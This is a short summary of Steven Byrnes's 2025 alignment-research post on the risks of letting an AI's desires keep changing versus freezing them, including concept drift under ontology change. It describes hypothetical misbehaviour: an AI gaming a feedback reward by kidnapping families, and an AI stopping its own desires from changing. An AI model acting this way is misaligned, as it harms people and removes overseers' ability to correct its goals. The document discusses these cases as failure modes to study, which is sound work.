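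*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) places Turner's plan among proposals that stop an AI's desires from changing at some point. If training continues indefinitely, the desires fit the reward more and more closely, including its errors. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to get it by kidnapping people's families. Stopping the changes avoids this, and an AI may stop them itself, just as someone might avoid cigarettes so as not to become addicted. Byrnes considers this tendency a strong default but not a certainty, because people are often glad that their desires have changed with age.

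Stopping an AI's desires from changing has its own dangers. Which desires it locks in may depend on the order of its training or even on a random number chosen at the start. Byrnes calls this the minor danger and says the major one is that the AI's concepts keep changing as it learns, so a fixed desire may come to refer to something else. A new situation can match some of a concept's associations and conflict with others, and nothing ensures that the AI will resolve the conflict as a person would. Since 2023, Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his own plan to find a concept such as human flourishing inside an AI and make it a permanent desire.

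One possible remedy is to choose a concept so precise that it still applies after any change of ontology. Byrnes doesn't think this is obviously hopeless, but he knows of no concept that would remain precise in every future an AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other dangerous AIs. Diamond might meet the first condition, but it fails the other two. A solution for diamond would therefore be useful only if the method also worked for a goal people wanted an AI to have.
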